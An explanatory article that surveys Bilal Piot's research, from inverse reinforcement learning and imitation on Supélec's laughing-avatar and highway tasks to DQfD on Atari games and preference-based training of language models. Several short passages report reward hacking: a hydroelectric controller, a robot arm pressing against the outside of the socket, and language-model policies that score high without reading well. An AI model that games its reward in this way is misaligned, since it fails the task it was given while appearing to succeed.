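# Bilal Piot's research on learning from humans: from imitation learning to preference-based alignment of language models

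## Piot's career, his papers and the basic ideas behind them

Bilal Piot is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Much of his work concerns the related problem of how a machine can learn from people. From 2012 to 2018, first at the French engineering school Supélec and later at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, he and his co-authors studied learning from recordings of an expert at work. From late 2023 he co-wrote several papers on training language models from human judgements about which of two answers is better. In both periods, one possible approach is to use the human data to estimate a reward function, a formula that scores how good each action is, and then look for the behaviour with the highest score. The other is to learn the behaviour directly from the data.

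### From Supélec to DeepMind

Piot began his doctorate in 2011, directed by Olivier Pietquin and co-directed by Matthieu Geist. Both taught at Supélec, where Geist belonged to the MaLIS (Machine Learning and Interactive Systems) group on the Metz campus. Geist (2016), in *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine*, the memoir he wrote to qualify as a research supervisor, lists the thesis as *Apprentissage hors-ligne avec Démonstrations Expertes* ("Offline Learning with Expert Demonstrations"), Université de Lorraine, 2014. "Offline" means that the program learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try things out for itself. An annex to the memoir gives the thesis a different title, about imitation and the transfer of skills between tasks, which may be an earlier working title. It also places Piot in a joint laboratory of the French research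 agency CNRS and Georgia Tech, with which Geist was also associated.

The team's work on imitation grew out of Ilhaire, a European project that ran from 2012 to 2014 and aimed to build avatars that laugh at the right moment. A designer can reward a program that books tickets by phone for a correct booking, but there is no obvious formula for a well-timed laugh. Geist names this difficulty as the motive for the work on imitation. Piot published a paper on the problem in 2014, *Predicting when to laugh with structured classification*.

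He then moved to Lille, where Pietquin had become a professor. The record of *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 journal article by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, lists Piot under both SequeL, the Lille team for sequential learning, and DeepMind in London. He had probably moved to DeepMind by April 2017, since the first version of Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), a DeepMind project, went online that month.

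### Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

The laughing avatar illustrates the field's basic terms. The *state* is what its sensors register about the person opposite at a given moment, such as whether they are sitting quietly or smiling. The avatar's *actions* are laughing and staying silent. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "laugh whenever the person smiles". The designer might give the avatar one point each time the person responds to its action with a smile, and this scoring rule is a *reward function*.

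A sensible agent looks beyond the next point. It tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, and a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward for every step of delay. The *action-value function*, Q, gives the sum that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, staying silent is worth 1 point to the avatar, because the person smiles politely at once and then loses interest. Laughing is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, because the person is puzzled for a moment and then smiles twice. Laughing therefore has the higher Q value, although silence brings a higher immediate reward. An agent with accurate Q values can pick the action with the highest one without a model of how people react.

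All this assumes that somebody can write down the reward function. McGill University's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences* use a hydroelectric plant in Quebec as a cautionary example. The controller had to produce as much power as possible while keeping water flow steady in the weeks when fish spawn and leaving enough water in a reservoir. The researchers spent a long time on formulas for these aims and ran into reward hacking, in which a program collects the reward in ways its designers did not intend. They eventually turned to a randomised search over policies.

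A *demonstration* avoids the need for the formula. Two people talk, one of them playing the expert, and a recording lists each state the expert met and the action the expert took. *Imitation learning*, in the narrow sense of copying, fits a policy to these pairs. With two possible actions, "laugh" and "stay silent", this is ordinary classification. The program predicts the action from the state and has to generalise to states that no recording covers. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, and the agent then learns a policy that maximises this reward.

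According to the McGill University slides, copying is the better choice when the policy is simpler to learn than the reward, and IRL is better when the reward is simpler. A reward also stays useful when the surroundings change. An avatar that has learned that smiles are the goal could adjust to a person with a different sense of humour, while one with a copied policy would keep laughing at the same moments as before. Geist similarly criticises plain classification for ignoring the effects of actions, which matter more in a control problem than the actions themselves. But with IRL, many reward functions fit the same recordings, even one that is zero everywhere, since every policy is then equally good. The program must also solve a full reinforcement learning problem once it has settled on a reward.

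People can also help without demonstrating anything. Few of us could perform a convincing avatar laugh on cue, but most could watch two short clips and say which looks more natural. Such a judgement is a *human comparison*. In a 2017 paper that the McGill University slides reproduce in part, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. They fitted a reward function to people's choices between clips while the agent learned to maximise it. For most of the tasks, between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is hard to imagine writing a reward by hand.

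### The standard recipe for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. The state is now a prompt x, such as a joke that somebody types, and the action is a whole response y. Developers usually start from a model they have already trained on good answers written by people, which is a form of imitation learning. This starting model, called the *reference policy*, produces pairs of responses to many prompts, and human raters mark the better one in each pair.

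The next step turns these marks into scores. It normally relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that every response has a single numerical score r and that only the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If one reply to the joke scores 2 and another scores 1, people should choose the first about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs, where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l is the one the rater rejected. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater preferred the first reply and 1.31 if the rater preferred the second, so less expected choices change the scores more.

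Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy π to earn a high score without moving too far from the reference policy π_ref. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the trained policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the penalty's weight. If the reference policy gives each of the two replies half the time, the best policy gives the better reply 73% of the time with β = 1 and almost always with β = 0.1. Developers want the penalty because a reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that moves far from the responses the raters saw can produce text that reads badly but still gets a high score.

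Like IRL, the recipe first estimates a reward and then maximises it, but it uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. It also makes the strong assumption that every response has one score. Under that assumption, people who mostly prefer A to B and B to C must mostly prefer A to C, but the preferences of real groups can be circular. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and the paper that introduced Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), both of which Piot co-authored in 2023, question the use of such scores.

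### What the publication record shows

Piot's publication record has a gap between the work on learning from humans that began around his thesis and these papers. ML Anthology's *Piot, Bilal*, which lists 37 publications up to 2025, has papers on demonstrations or IRL from 2012 until DQfD, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018. The next entries on learning from people date from 2024, when the preference papers reached conferences.

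That list omits many papers, including the 2017 journal article and a 2014 paper on imitation at the AAMAS conference. The *BibTeX records* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, are more complete and change the date at which the gap starts. In May 2018 Piot and several of his DQfD co-authors posted *Observe and Look Further*, on Atari games. *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, about agents that learn by watching another agent, went online in 2017 but did not appear at a conference until May 2019. The IPO paper followed in October 2023. Measured by first postings, the gap runs from May 2018 to October 2023, which is still more than five years. A 2021 report with nineteen authors, on the errors that sequence models make when they have to act, comes closest to an exception.

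In between, Piot also worked on other topics. dblp lists several papers on exploration, the problem of getting an agent to try things it has not tried before. Among them is Agent57 (2020), which used human scores on Atari games as the benchmark to beat. Piot also worked on learning representations of images without labels. Between 2015 and 2018 he wrote five conference papers with Julien Pérolat on computing strategies for games with several players, and both contributed to a 2022 paper on the board game Stratego. Piot's later work on Nash learning treats human preference as a game between two policies, so it seems to owe at least as much to the game papers as to the work on demonstrations.

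Piot's later papers still include work on reward models. *RRM: Robust Reward Model Training Mitigates Reward Hacking*, one of the 2025 papers in ML Anthology's list, is about improving them.

The people are a stronger link than the dates. dblp's author lists give the following picture of five researchers who worked with Piot:

| Co-author | Joint papers on demonstrations, IRL or observation | Other joint papers before the preference work | Joint preference papers |
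|---|---|---|---|
| Olivier Pietquin | 2012–2019, including DQfD | until 2018 | none |
| Matthieu Geist | 2012–2017, not DQfD | until 2017 | Nash learning |
| Rémi Munos | 2017–2019, not DQfD | from 2017 | IPO, Nash learning and others |
| Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar | 2018, not DQfD | from 2017 | IPO, Nash learning and others |
| Michal Valko | none | from 2020 | IPO, Nash learning and others |

Pietquin worked with Piot at Supélec and on DQfD, but not on the later preference papers. Geist worked with him again on Nash learning, after six years without a joint paper. The most interesting overlap is in *Observe and Look Further*, which Piot, Azar and Munos wrote with Pietquin and the DQfD group. The same three were later among the IPO paper's seven authors. Munos had an even older link to the Supélec group, having reviewed Geist's doctoral thesis in 2009. Still, most of the preference team first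 worked together on exploration and representation learning, and shared authors do not prove that the preference work drew on the same idea as the imitation work.

Author order also limits what can be credited to Piot personally. He is first author of most of the early papers with Geist and Pietquin from 2013 onwards, including the one on whether it is worth estimating a reward function. He is sixth of fourteen authors on DQfD, third of seven on the IPO paper, and last of eighteen on Nash learning. In machine learning the last author is often a senior researcher who led the work, but this custom isn't always followed, and it doesn't show who had which idea.

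The idea that one question connects Piot's work, from the laughing avatar to the language models, is an interpretation of the papers, not his own account of his career. Geist's memoir predates the preference papers by seven years, and bibliographies don't include Piot's reasons for doing the work.

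## Recovering a reward or copying the expert: the Supélec papers, 2012–2017

When the Supélec group began to study imitation in 2010, most IRL algorithms started with a guess at the reward, worked out the best policy for it, compared the resulting behaviour with the expert's, adjusted the guess and repeated the process. Each round required solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and many of the algorithms also needed a simulator of the environment. When a machine talks or laughs with people, those people are its environment, and they are hard to simulate. Geist therefore thought IRL would be of little use for such machines until it could do without the repeated rounds.

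Copying avoids all this, because a classifier that has learned the expert's choices is ready to act. But one wrong choice can take it into a state the expert never visited, where further mistakes are more likely. In a reinforcement learning lecture at EPFL, Cevher (2025) still lists these cascading errors as the drawback of copying. Cevher also criticizes IRL for needing a lot of data and scaling poorly to large problems.

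Recovering a reward can still be worth the extra work, because a reward remains valid when the environment changes and can describe a task very compactly. A driver's reward might be "go fast, stay on the road and don't hit anything", while the driver's policy has to specify an action for every traffic situation.

### SCIRL: a reward from a classifier

Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, found a way to get a reward without the repeated guessing. Their algorithm, SCIRL, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by the designer, such as the car's speed or whether the person opposite is smiling. It then only has to find the weights θ.

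For each feature, the program estimates how much of it the expert goes on to collect after taking action a in state s, with the usual discount for delay. These totals form the *feature expectation*, μ(s, a). Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expert's Q value is the same weighted sum of the totals:

Q(s, a) = θ · μ(s, a)

A classifier then searches for weights that give the expert's action the highest score in each recorded state, and those weights define the reward. Suppose the only feature for the laughing avatar is the person's smile. In the earlier example, silence led to a total of 1 and laughing to a total of 1.71, so if the expert laughs, the weight on smiles must be positive for laughing to score higher. A program that considered only the next moment would give smiles a negative weight, because silence brings a smile sooner.

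SCIRL also avoids the useless reward that is zero everywhere. With all weights at zero, every action ties and the classifier can only choose at random, which is its worst possible result.

Estimating the totals is much easier than finding an optimal policy, but the recordings show only what followed the expert's own actions. The researchers assumed that any other action merely delays the expert's action by one step, so they estimated its total by multiplying the expert's by γ. Their theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut.

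Even so, SCIRL came close to the expert's performance on a simulated three-lane highway after training on about 100 recorded steps of expert driving. It matched an older algorithm that had a full model of the simulator, and ran roughly a hundred times faster. A plain classifier trained on 400 steps did worse than SCIRL trained on about ten.

Piot was the third of four authors on the SCIRL paper. Klein's doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse* (2013), presents SCIRL as one of its major contributions.

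### Why theory favoured copying

SCIRL still outputs a reward, so the agent has one reinforcement learning problem left to solve before it can act. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked in their subtitle whether it is "worth estimating a reward function" at all. They first proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by copying:

V_expert − V_copy ≤ 2 · C · ‖R‖ · ε / (1 − γ)²

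- V_expert and V_copy are the total discounted rewards that the expert and the copy can expect, averaged over starting states drawn in the same way as those in the recordings.
- ε is the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert in such a state.
- ‖R‖ is the largest reward or penalty possible in a single step.
- γ is the discount factor.
- C measures how well the recordings cover the states that the expert goes on to visit. It equals 1 if each state appears in the recordings as often as the expert visits it in the long run, and it grows if the coverage is poor.

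With C = 1, ‖R‖ = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 2 × 0.001 / 0.01² = 20. An agent that earns the maximum reward at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a copy that agrees with the expert 999 times in 1,000 could still lose a fifth of the largest achievable value.

The formula contains a square because the length of the discounted future enters the proof twice, in the expected number of mistakes and in the loss from each. With γ = 0.99, that future counts for as much as 100 full steps, so an error rate of 0.001 gives 0.1 expected mistakes. Each mistake can lower the return by up to 200, the difference between a reward of 1 and a reward of −1 at every later step, so the bound is 0.1 × 200 = 20. If the copy makes ten times as many mistakes, the bound rises to 200, the largest possible gap between any two policies, and no longer guarantees anything.

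This was still an improvement on a similar bound that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had proved in 2010 for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If the discount is treated as equivalent to 100 steps, as Piot and colleagues informally suggest, the older formula gives a limit of about 632 for the same error rate.

For SCIRL, the corresponding bound is:

V_best − V_expert ≤ C_f / (1 − γ) · (2 · ‖R‖ · ε / (1 − γ) + ε_Q)

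V_best is the value of the best possible policy, and the reward here is the one SCIRL estimated. ε_Q is the error from estimating the feature totals. C_f is like C but concerns the states that the best policy for the estimated reward would visit, so it can exceed 1 even when the recordings cover the expert's states perfectly. With C_f = 1 and ε_Q = 0, the limit is again 20, and an ε_Q of 0.1 would add 10. On this comparison, estimating a reward only adds errors, and the paper concludes that theory gives no particular reason to use IRL.

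However, the copying bound holds for any reward, including the unknown one that the expert is pursuing, while the SCIRL bound holds only for the reward that SCIRL outputs. It guarantees that the expert's behaviour is nearly optimal for that reward, but doesn't limit how badly an agent trained on it might do by the expert's real one. Geist points out this difference in his memoir, and adds that the bounds may be far from the losses that occur in practice. Copying therefore has the more useful guarantee, but the theory doesn't show which method imitates better.

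### What happened in random decision problems

The researchers next tested both approaches on 100 randomly generated decision problems. Each had 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, and every action led to one of 2 to 5 possible next states. For each problem, they computed an optimal policy to serve as the expert and drew 100 sets of recordings at each of several lengths, from 50 to 500 steps. They compared a plain classifier with two IRL algorithms, SCIRL and Relative Entropy IRL, and measured what share of the expert's value each lost.

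The shape of the reward determined the outcome, although none of the programs had access to the reward. The researchers ran the whole test with three reward shapes, then made 50 changes to the dynamics of each problem. Each change kept the same possible next states for an action but altered their probabilities.

| Shape of the hidden reward | Original dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: a random value for every combination of state and action | Copying did better as recordings grew longer | Copying did better |
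| Sparse: a reward for at most one combination in 50 | IRL did better | With enough data, IRL beat even a perfect copy of the expert's old policy |
| State-only: a random value for each state, whatever the action | IRL did better, by more | IRL beat the perfect copy with less data |

The "perfect copy" was the expert's complete policy for the original dynamics. This is the most that can be learned by copying, so more demonstrations from the original environment would not have closed the gap.

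Piot and colleagues explain the pattern by how far ahead the agent has to look. If every action brings its own reward, a mistake does little harm because the next state offers similar rewards. An IRL algorithm also has many separate values to estimate in that case. If rewards are rare, or depend only on where the agent ends up, one wrong action can make it miss many later rewards. The explanation is plausible, but the authors acknowledge that they have no proof of it.

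The experiments also made IRL easier in one respect. Once an algorithm had estimated a reward, the researchers computed the best policy for it using the exact probabilities of every next state, so that planning errors would not obscure the quality of the reward. An avatar in a real conversation would not know these probabilities and would have to learn how people react before it could use the reward.

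Geist later called the answer to the paper's question "simple but incomplete". It depends on how much the dynamics matter, what data are available and how hard it is to find a good policy once the reward is known.

### RCAL: copying with a penalty on the implied reward

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, tried to keep the simplicity of copying while taking account of what actions lead to. Their algorithm, RCAL, starts from the *large-margin loss*, which the plain classifier in the 2013 comparison had also used. The classifier gives every action a score q(s, a), and training minimises the average over the recordings of

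max_a [q(s, a) + l(s, a)] − q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action. The margin l is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. Suppose the expert laughs, and the classifier gives laughing a score of 2 and silence a score of 1.5. The margin raises silence to 2.5, so the loss is 0.5. The loss falls to zero once laughing scores at least 1 more than silence, so training pushes the score of the expert's action clearly above the others. DQfD later reused this loss for Atari games.

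Such scores rank the actions in each state, but nothing connects them from one state to the next. Optimal Q values do have such a connection, known as the Bellman equation. The best total that an agent can expect after an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted best total from the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

The E averages over the possible next states. Moving the last term to the other side gives the *inverse Bellman equation*:

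R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

In the avatar example, laughing has a Q value of 1.71. The person is puzzled at first and then smiles twice, so the value from the next state on is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The immediate reward for laughing is therefore 1.71 − 0.9 × 1.9 = 0, which is correct, as the person hasn't smiled yet. We can do the same calculation with any classifier's scores by treating them as optimal Q values. This gives a particular reward, even if the classifier's designer didn't have one in mind.

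Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, had already used this equation to recover rewards. Their method, CSI, first trains a classifier and calculates the reward its scores imply at each recorded step. It then uses regression on these values to predict rewards elsewhere. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, proposed a similar method as an alternative to the repeated planning and delicate optimisation that practical IRL often still involves.

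RCAL uses the implied reward differently. It never hands the reward to a planner, but adds its size to the large-margin loss as a penalty:

large-margin loss + λ · average of |q(s, a) − γ · max_a′ q(s′, a′)|

The average runs over recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. They don't have to come from the expert, since even random behaviour shows what actions lead to. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the researchers kept it at 0.1 throughout. The penalty favours scores that imply zero reward on most steps. The researchers chose it because the 2013 results suggested that a classifier most needed improvement when rewards were sparse.

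RCAL minimises this sum with *boosting*, which builds the scores by adding up small decision trees, each correcting the total so far. Unlike with SCIRL, the designer therefore doesn't need to choose features.

The researchers returned to the highway simulator to test RCAL. At first they gave every algorithm only five recordings of expert driving. The IRL algorithms failed because the planning method that was supposed to turn their rewards into policies no longer had access to the exact probabilities and couldn't work with so little data. RCAL did better than the same classifier without the penalty.

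The researchers then added 100 random drives of ten steps each. Planning now worked, and SCIRL drove about as well as RCAL, although RCAL reached its best performance with fewer demonstrations. The classifier without the penalty performed far worse. RCAL used 30 trees, while SCIRL used 3,645 features, with 729 describing the traffic for each of five actions.

RCAL's penalty suits sparse rewards, and the hidden reward was fairly sparse in both of the paper's tests, the highway and a set of random problems where one state in ten gave a reward. Geist reports that RCAL also generally did better than both classification and IRL in settings that favoured one or the other. But he notes that it has no theoretical guarantee and that its training procedure may settle on scores that are not the best available. RCAL learns from the consequences of actions, but it outputs a fixed policy, so it copes poorly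 with changed dynamics and loses the main practical advantage of having a reward.

### A one-to-one map between the two problems

In *Bridging the Gap*, published online in 2016 and in print in 2017, Piot and colleagues used the inverse Bellman equation to make a more general claim. They redefined copying and IRL so that every solution to one problem corresponds to exactly one solution to the other. Geist explains the argument in his memoir and refers to Piot's 2014 thesis for the details.

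The new definitions are based on a *set-policy*, which assigns to each state a set of acceptable actions instead of a single one. If an expert sometimes laughs at a joke and sometimes answers with another joke, the set contains both actions but not silence. To copy this expert, a program must find scores for which exactly these two actions tie for first place, and to solve the IRL problem, it must find a reward for which exactly these two are optimal.

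Applying the inverse Bellman equation to any scores that solve the copying problem gives a reward whose optimal Q values are those scores, so the same two actions are optimal. Conversely, every reward has exactly one optimal Q function, and if the reward solves the IRL problem, that function solves the copying problem. Each solution of one problem therefore corresponds to exactly one solution of the other.

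The definitions also rule out the zero reward, unless the expert's set includes every action in every state. For practical use, Geist describes a looser requirement that every action optimal for the estimated reward must belong to the expert's set. If the expert is optimal, an agent that optimizes this reward will also be optimal for the expert's unknown reward, even if it never takes some of the actions in the expert's set.

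Both earlier algorithms fit into this scheme. CSI finds the scores and then converts them into a reward. SCIRL searches for a reward whose Q values rank the expert's actions highest. According to the paper's abstract, algorithms derived from set-policies outperformed standard imitation and IRL methods and gave more robust results.

The choice between copying and IRL still matters despite the map. Computing a reward from scores takes one subtraction per state and action if the probabilities of the next states are known, but computing scores from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. The map also depends on the next-state probabilities. When they change, the same reward corresponds to different scores, which is why optimizing a reward could still work better than copying the expert perfectly in the 2013 experiments. Many rewards fit the same recordings, and the map doesn't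 identify which one the expert had.

### Simulated experts and real people

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from small artificial problems. Those in the 2013 comparison had at most 1,000 combinations of state and action, few enough to list in a table. The experts in that comparison and in the highway experiments were optimal policies computed from a known reward, so the results don't show how well the methods learn from real people, who hesitate, make mistakes and disagree with each other.

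Most of the IRL work assumed that the expert was optimal. The copying bound doesn't need this assumption, but it only guarantees a result close to the expert's own, so a copy of a mediocre expert may be just as mediocre. In their conclusion, Piot and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could handle differences between people by treating each person as a changed version of the same decision problem and learning a single reward from all of them.

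El Asri, Piot and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning*, removed the need for good demonstrations. Their algorithm learns a reward from recordings of good or bad behaviour to which an expert has given overall scores. A company could have an expert score old logs from a system already in use. The expert judges behaviour instead of demonstrating it, as human raters do in the later work on language models. The question of whether to estimate a reward came up again in that work.

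## Human play as a starting point for reinforcement learning: DQfD

A video game keeps score, so a program doesn't have to infer the reward from an expert's behaviour. It can learn from the score alone, but first it has to score some points. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, several hundred steps can separate one reward from the next, and an agent that presses buttons at random has little chance of reaching even the first. A recording of a human player shows the agent where to find these rewards.

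### The 2014 precursor

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, gave this setting the name "reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations". As in RCAL, the program receives a fixed set of demonstrations and a fixed set of transitions, which can come from random behaviour. Here each transition (s, a, r, s′) also includes the reward r. The program looks for the best policy for the reward, which may be better than the expert's. It does so by minimising

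average of (r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))² + λ · large-margin loss

The part in brackets is the *Bellman residual*, the amount by which the Q values fail to satisfy the Bellman equation. If it is small everywhere, the Q values are close to the optimal ones. The large-margin loss comes from RCAL, whose penalty is the same residual with the reward set to zero and the square replaced by an absolute value. The two algorithms, both from 2014, therefore differ mainly in whether the program receives the reward.

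Beomjoon Kim and colleagues had already combined the two kinds of data in 2013 in an algorithm called APID, which alternates between estimating the Q values of its current policy and improving that policy. Piot and colleagues objected that the current policy may at first be very different from the expert's, so the expert's actions may not have the highest Q values under it, and the two parts of the loss can conflict. Under optimal Q values, a good expert's actions should have the highest values or close to them. The expert may sometimes be wrong, so the margin is only a preference, weighted by λ.

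The experts were again computed policies. On 100 random decision problems, the new method and APID did about equally well, and both beat a classifier trained only on the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained only on the random transitions. On the highway simulator, the new method clearly beat APID, which had too little data to weight its thousands of features.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (DQfD; Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) cites this earlier paper by Piot and his co-authors for the name of the setting, a similar set-up and the large-margin loss. Piot and his co-authors had taken that loss from work by Nathan Ratliff and colleagues. DQfD replaces the earlier paper's decision trees with a deep neural network, trains the network on the demonstrations first, and then lets the agent collect more data by playing.

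### Training on the demonstrations

DQfD builds on DQN, DeepMind's Atari agent, whose network takes the last four screen images and outputs a Q value for each possible joystick action. Before it plays at all, DQfD makes 750,000 updates to this network using only recorded human play. Each update reduces the sum of four losses:

- The *one-step loss* is the squared Bellman residual. Without a loss of this kind, nothing would connect the values of consecutive states, and later reinforcement learning would start from values that make no sense as predictions of reward.
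- The *ten-step loss* does the same with the sum of the next ten rewards plus the value of the state after them. It carries news of a reward back to earlier states much faster, which helps when there are few recordings.
- The *large-margin loss* pushes the human's action above the others by 0.8. Without it, the network has no data on actions the human never took and may assign one of them an absurdly high value. The Bellman equation uses the highest value in the next state, so the error would then spread to earlier states.
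- The *weight penalty* discourages large numbers in the network, so that it doesn't simply memorise a small set of recordings.

Suppose the human jumps over a gap, and the network gives jumping a value of 2.0, moving left 1.5 and moving right 2.3. Adding the margin of 0.8 to the two actions the human didn't choose gives 2.3 for left and 3.1 for right. The highest number is now 3.1, so the loss is 3.1 − 2.0 = 1.1. Training raises the value of jumping and lowers that of moving right. Once these values reach 2.7 and 1.8, for example, the highest number is the 2.7 for jumping, and the loss is zero.

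### Learning from play

The agent then starts to play, choosing the action with the highest Q value except for a random move 1% of the time. It stores its experience in a *replay memory* and draws batches of transitions from it for further training. When the memory is full, new experience overwrites the agent's oldest, but never the demonstrations. The large-margin loss applies only to the human's transitions, since the agent should not learn to imitate its own early mistakes.

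The agent draws a transition more often if its last prediction for it was badly wrong, and human transitions get a bonus. These priorities determine the share of human data in each batch. With the paper's settings, the agent draws a perfectly predicted human transition about 16 times as often as a perfectly predicted one of its own. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two of the hardest games, the share of human data grew during training. Hester and colleagues suggest that the recordings become more useful as the agent reaches new screens.

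DQfD also scales rewards differently from earlier versions of DQN, which capped every reward at 1. In Private Eye, that cap made 25,000 points count the same as 10. DQfD takes a logarithm instead, which turns these rewards into about 10.1 and 2.4.

### Results on 42 Atari games

The researchers chose 42 games at random and had a human play each one three to twelve times. This gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game, far fewer than the 30 million human moves that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned from. They compared DQfD with PDD DQN, a strong version of DQN that used no demonstrations, and with a network that only imitated the human.

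DQfD outscored PDD DQN over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and PDD DQN needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best human demonstration in 14 games and the worst in 29. Pure imitation scored below the human in every game. In 11 games, DQfD achieved the highest score of any deep reinforcement learning agent up to 2017.

The average scores over each agent's best three million steps show how much the benefit varied:

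| Game | Best demonstration | DQfD | PDD DQN | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Pitfall | 47,821 | 57 | 0 | 183 |

By this measure PDD DQN was ahead in 22 of the 42 games, though often by very little. Demonstrations almost always gave the agent a better start, but they made a lasting difference mainly in games where rewards were hard to find. Even in those games DQfD scored far below the human, and in Pitfall and Private Eye it did no better than imitation.

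The researchers removed the large-margin loss and the ten-step loss, one at a time, on Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert. Without the large-margin loss, the agent started much lower and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss lowered initial performance nearly as much. They also tried three other ways of giving demonstrations to DQN. Two only put human transitions into the replay memory and did much worse than DQfD. The third also trained the network to predict the human's action, using a different loss from DQfD's, and came closer to DQfD's performance.

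### A known reward and an imperfect human

DQfD needs an environment that supplies a reward, so it would not help with the laughing avatar, but the reward can be very simple. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017), Vecerik, Hester, Piot and colleagues taught a robot arm to insert a clip into a housing. The arm received 10 points for a successful insertion and nothing otherwise. Engineers usually add a *shaping reward* for getting closer to the goal, but in early tests a simple version led the arm to press the plug against the outside of the socket. With 100 demonstrations per task, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time, the agent learned without a shaping reward. In simulation, it could learn the clip task from a single demonstration.

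A drawback of the large-margin loss is that it favours the human's action even when another action is better. This can prevent the agent from making small improvements on the human's play, but not large ones. Suppose that in the example above, jumping is really worth 2.0 and moving right 2.3. If the squared errors for these two values and the large-margin loss have equal weight, their sum is lowest when the network's estimates are 2.5 for jumping and 1.8 for moving right, so the agent would keep jumping. If moving right were worth 5, the estimates would be 2.5 for jumping and 4.5 for moving right, and the agent would move right.

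Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) warned in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* that methods that combine imitation and reinforcement losses can be very sensitive to noisy demonstrations. They proposed a single reinforcement learning objective, so that the agent doesn't have to mimic every example. *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations* (2022) includes DQfD among methods that ignore the expert's imperfections and often struggle to outperform the expert. The Atari results partly support this, since DQfD failed to beat the best demonstration in two thirds of the games. But many of those demonstrations were very good, and PDD DQN, which learned without demonstrations, also fell short of them in many of the same games.

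The robot agent kept the demonstrations in its replay memory and learned from them as it did from its own experience, without an imitation loss. It usually completed the task in a quarter to half of the steps the human had needed.

### Observe and Look Further

In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) tested an agent, Ape-X DQfD, on the same 42 games. They designed it to handle rewards of very different sizes, plan further ahead and find rare rewards.

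For the first problem, they left the game's rewards alone and compressed the Q values with the function

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

This compression turns 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into about 199, so the network doesn't have to output huge numbers. To compute a training target, the agent converts the next state's value back to the original scale, adds the reward and compresses the result. In a game without randomness, the compression leaves the best policy unchanged.

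To make the agent plan further ahead, the researchers raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999. A reward 500 steps away then keeps 61% of its value instead of 0.7%. This normally makes training unstable, because neighbouring states have almost the same value and an update to one easily disturbs the next. The researchers therefore added a loss that penalises changes to the next state's value. Without this loss, performance eventually collapsed.

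The later agent still relied on demonstrations to find rare rewards but, unlike DQfD, had no separate training phase. Human demonstrations made up a quarter of every batch throughout training, and the large-margin loss applied only to the human's best episode. With a somewhat larger network, the agent beat an average human in 40 of the 42 games and the best demonstration in 34. It was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In Pitfall it scored 3,997, far more than DQfD but less than the average human's 6,464.

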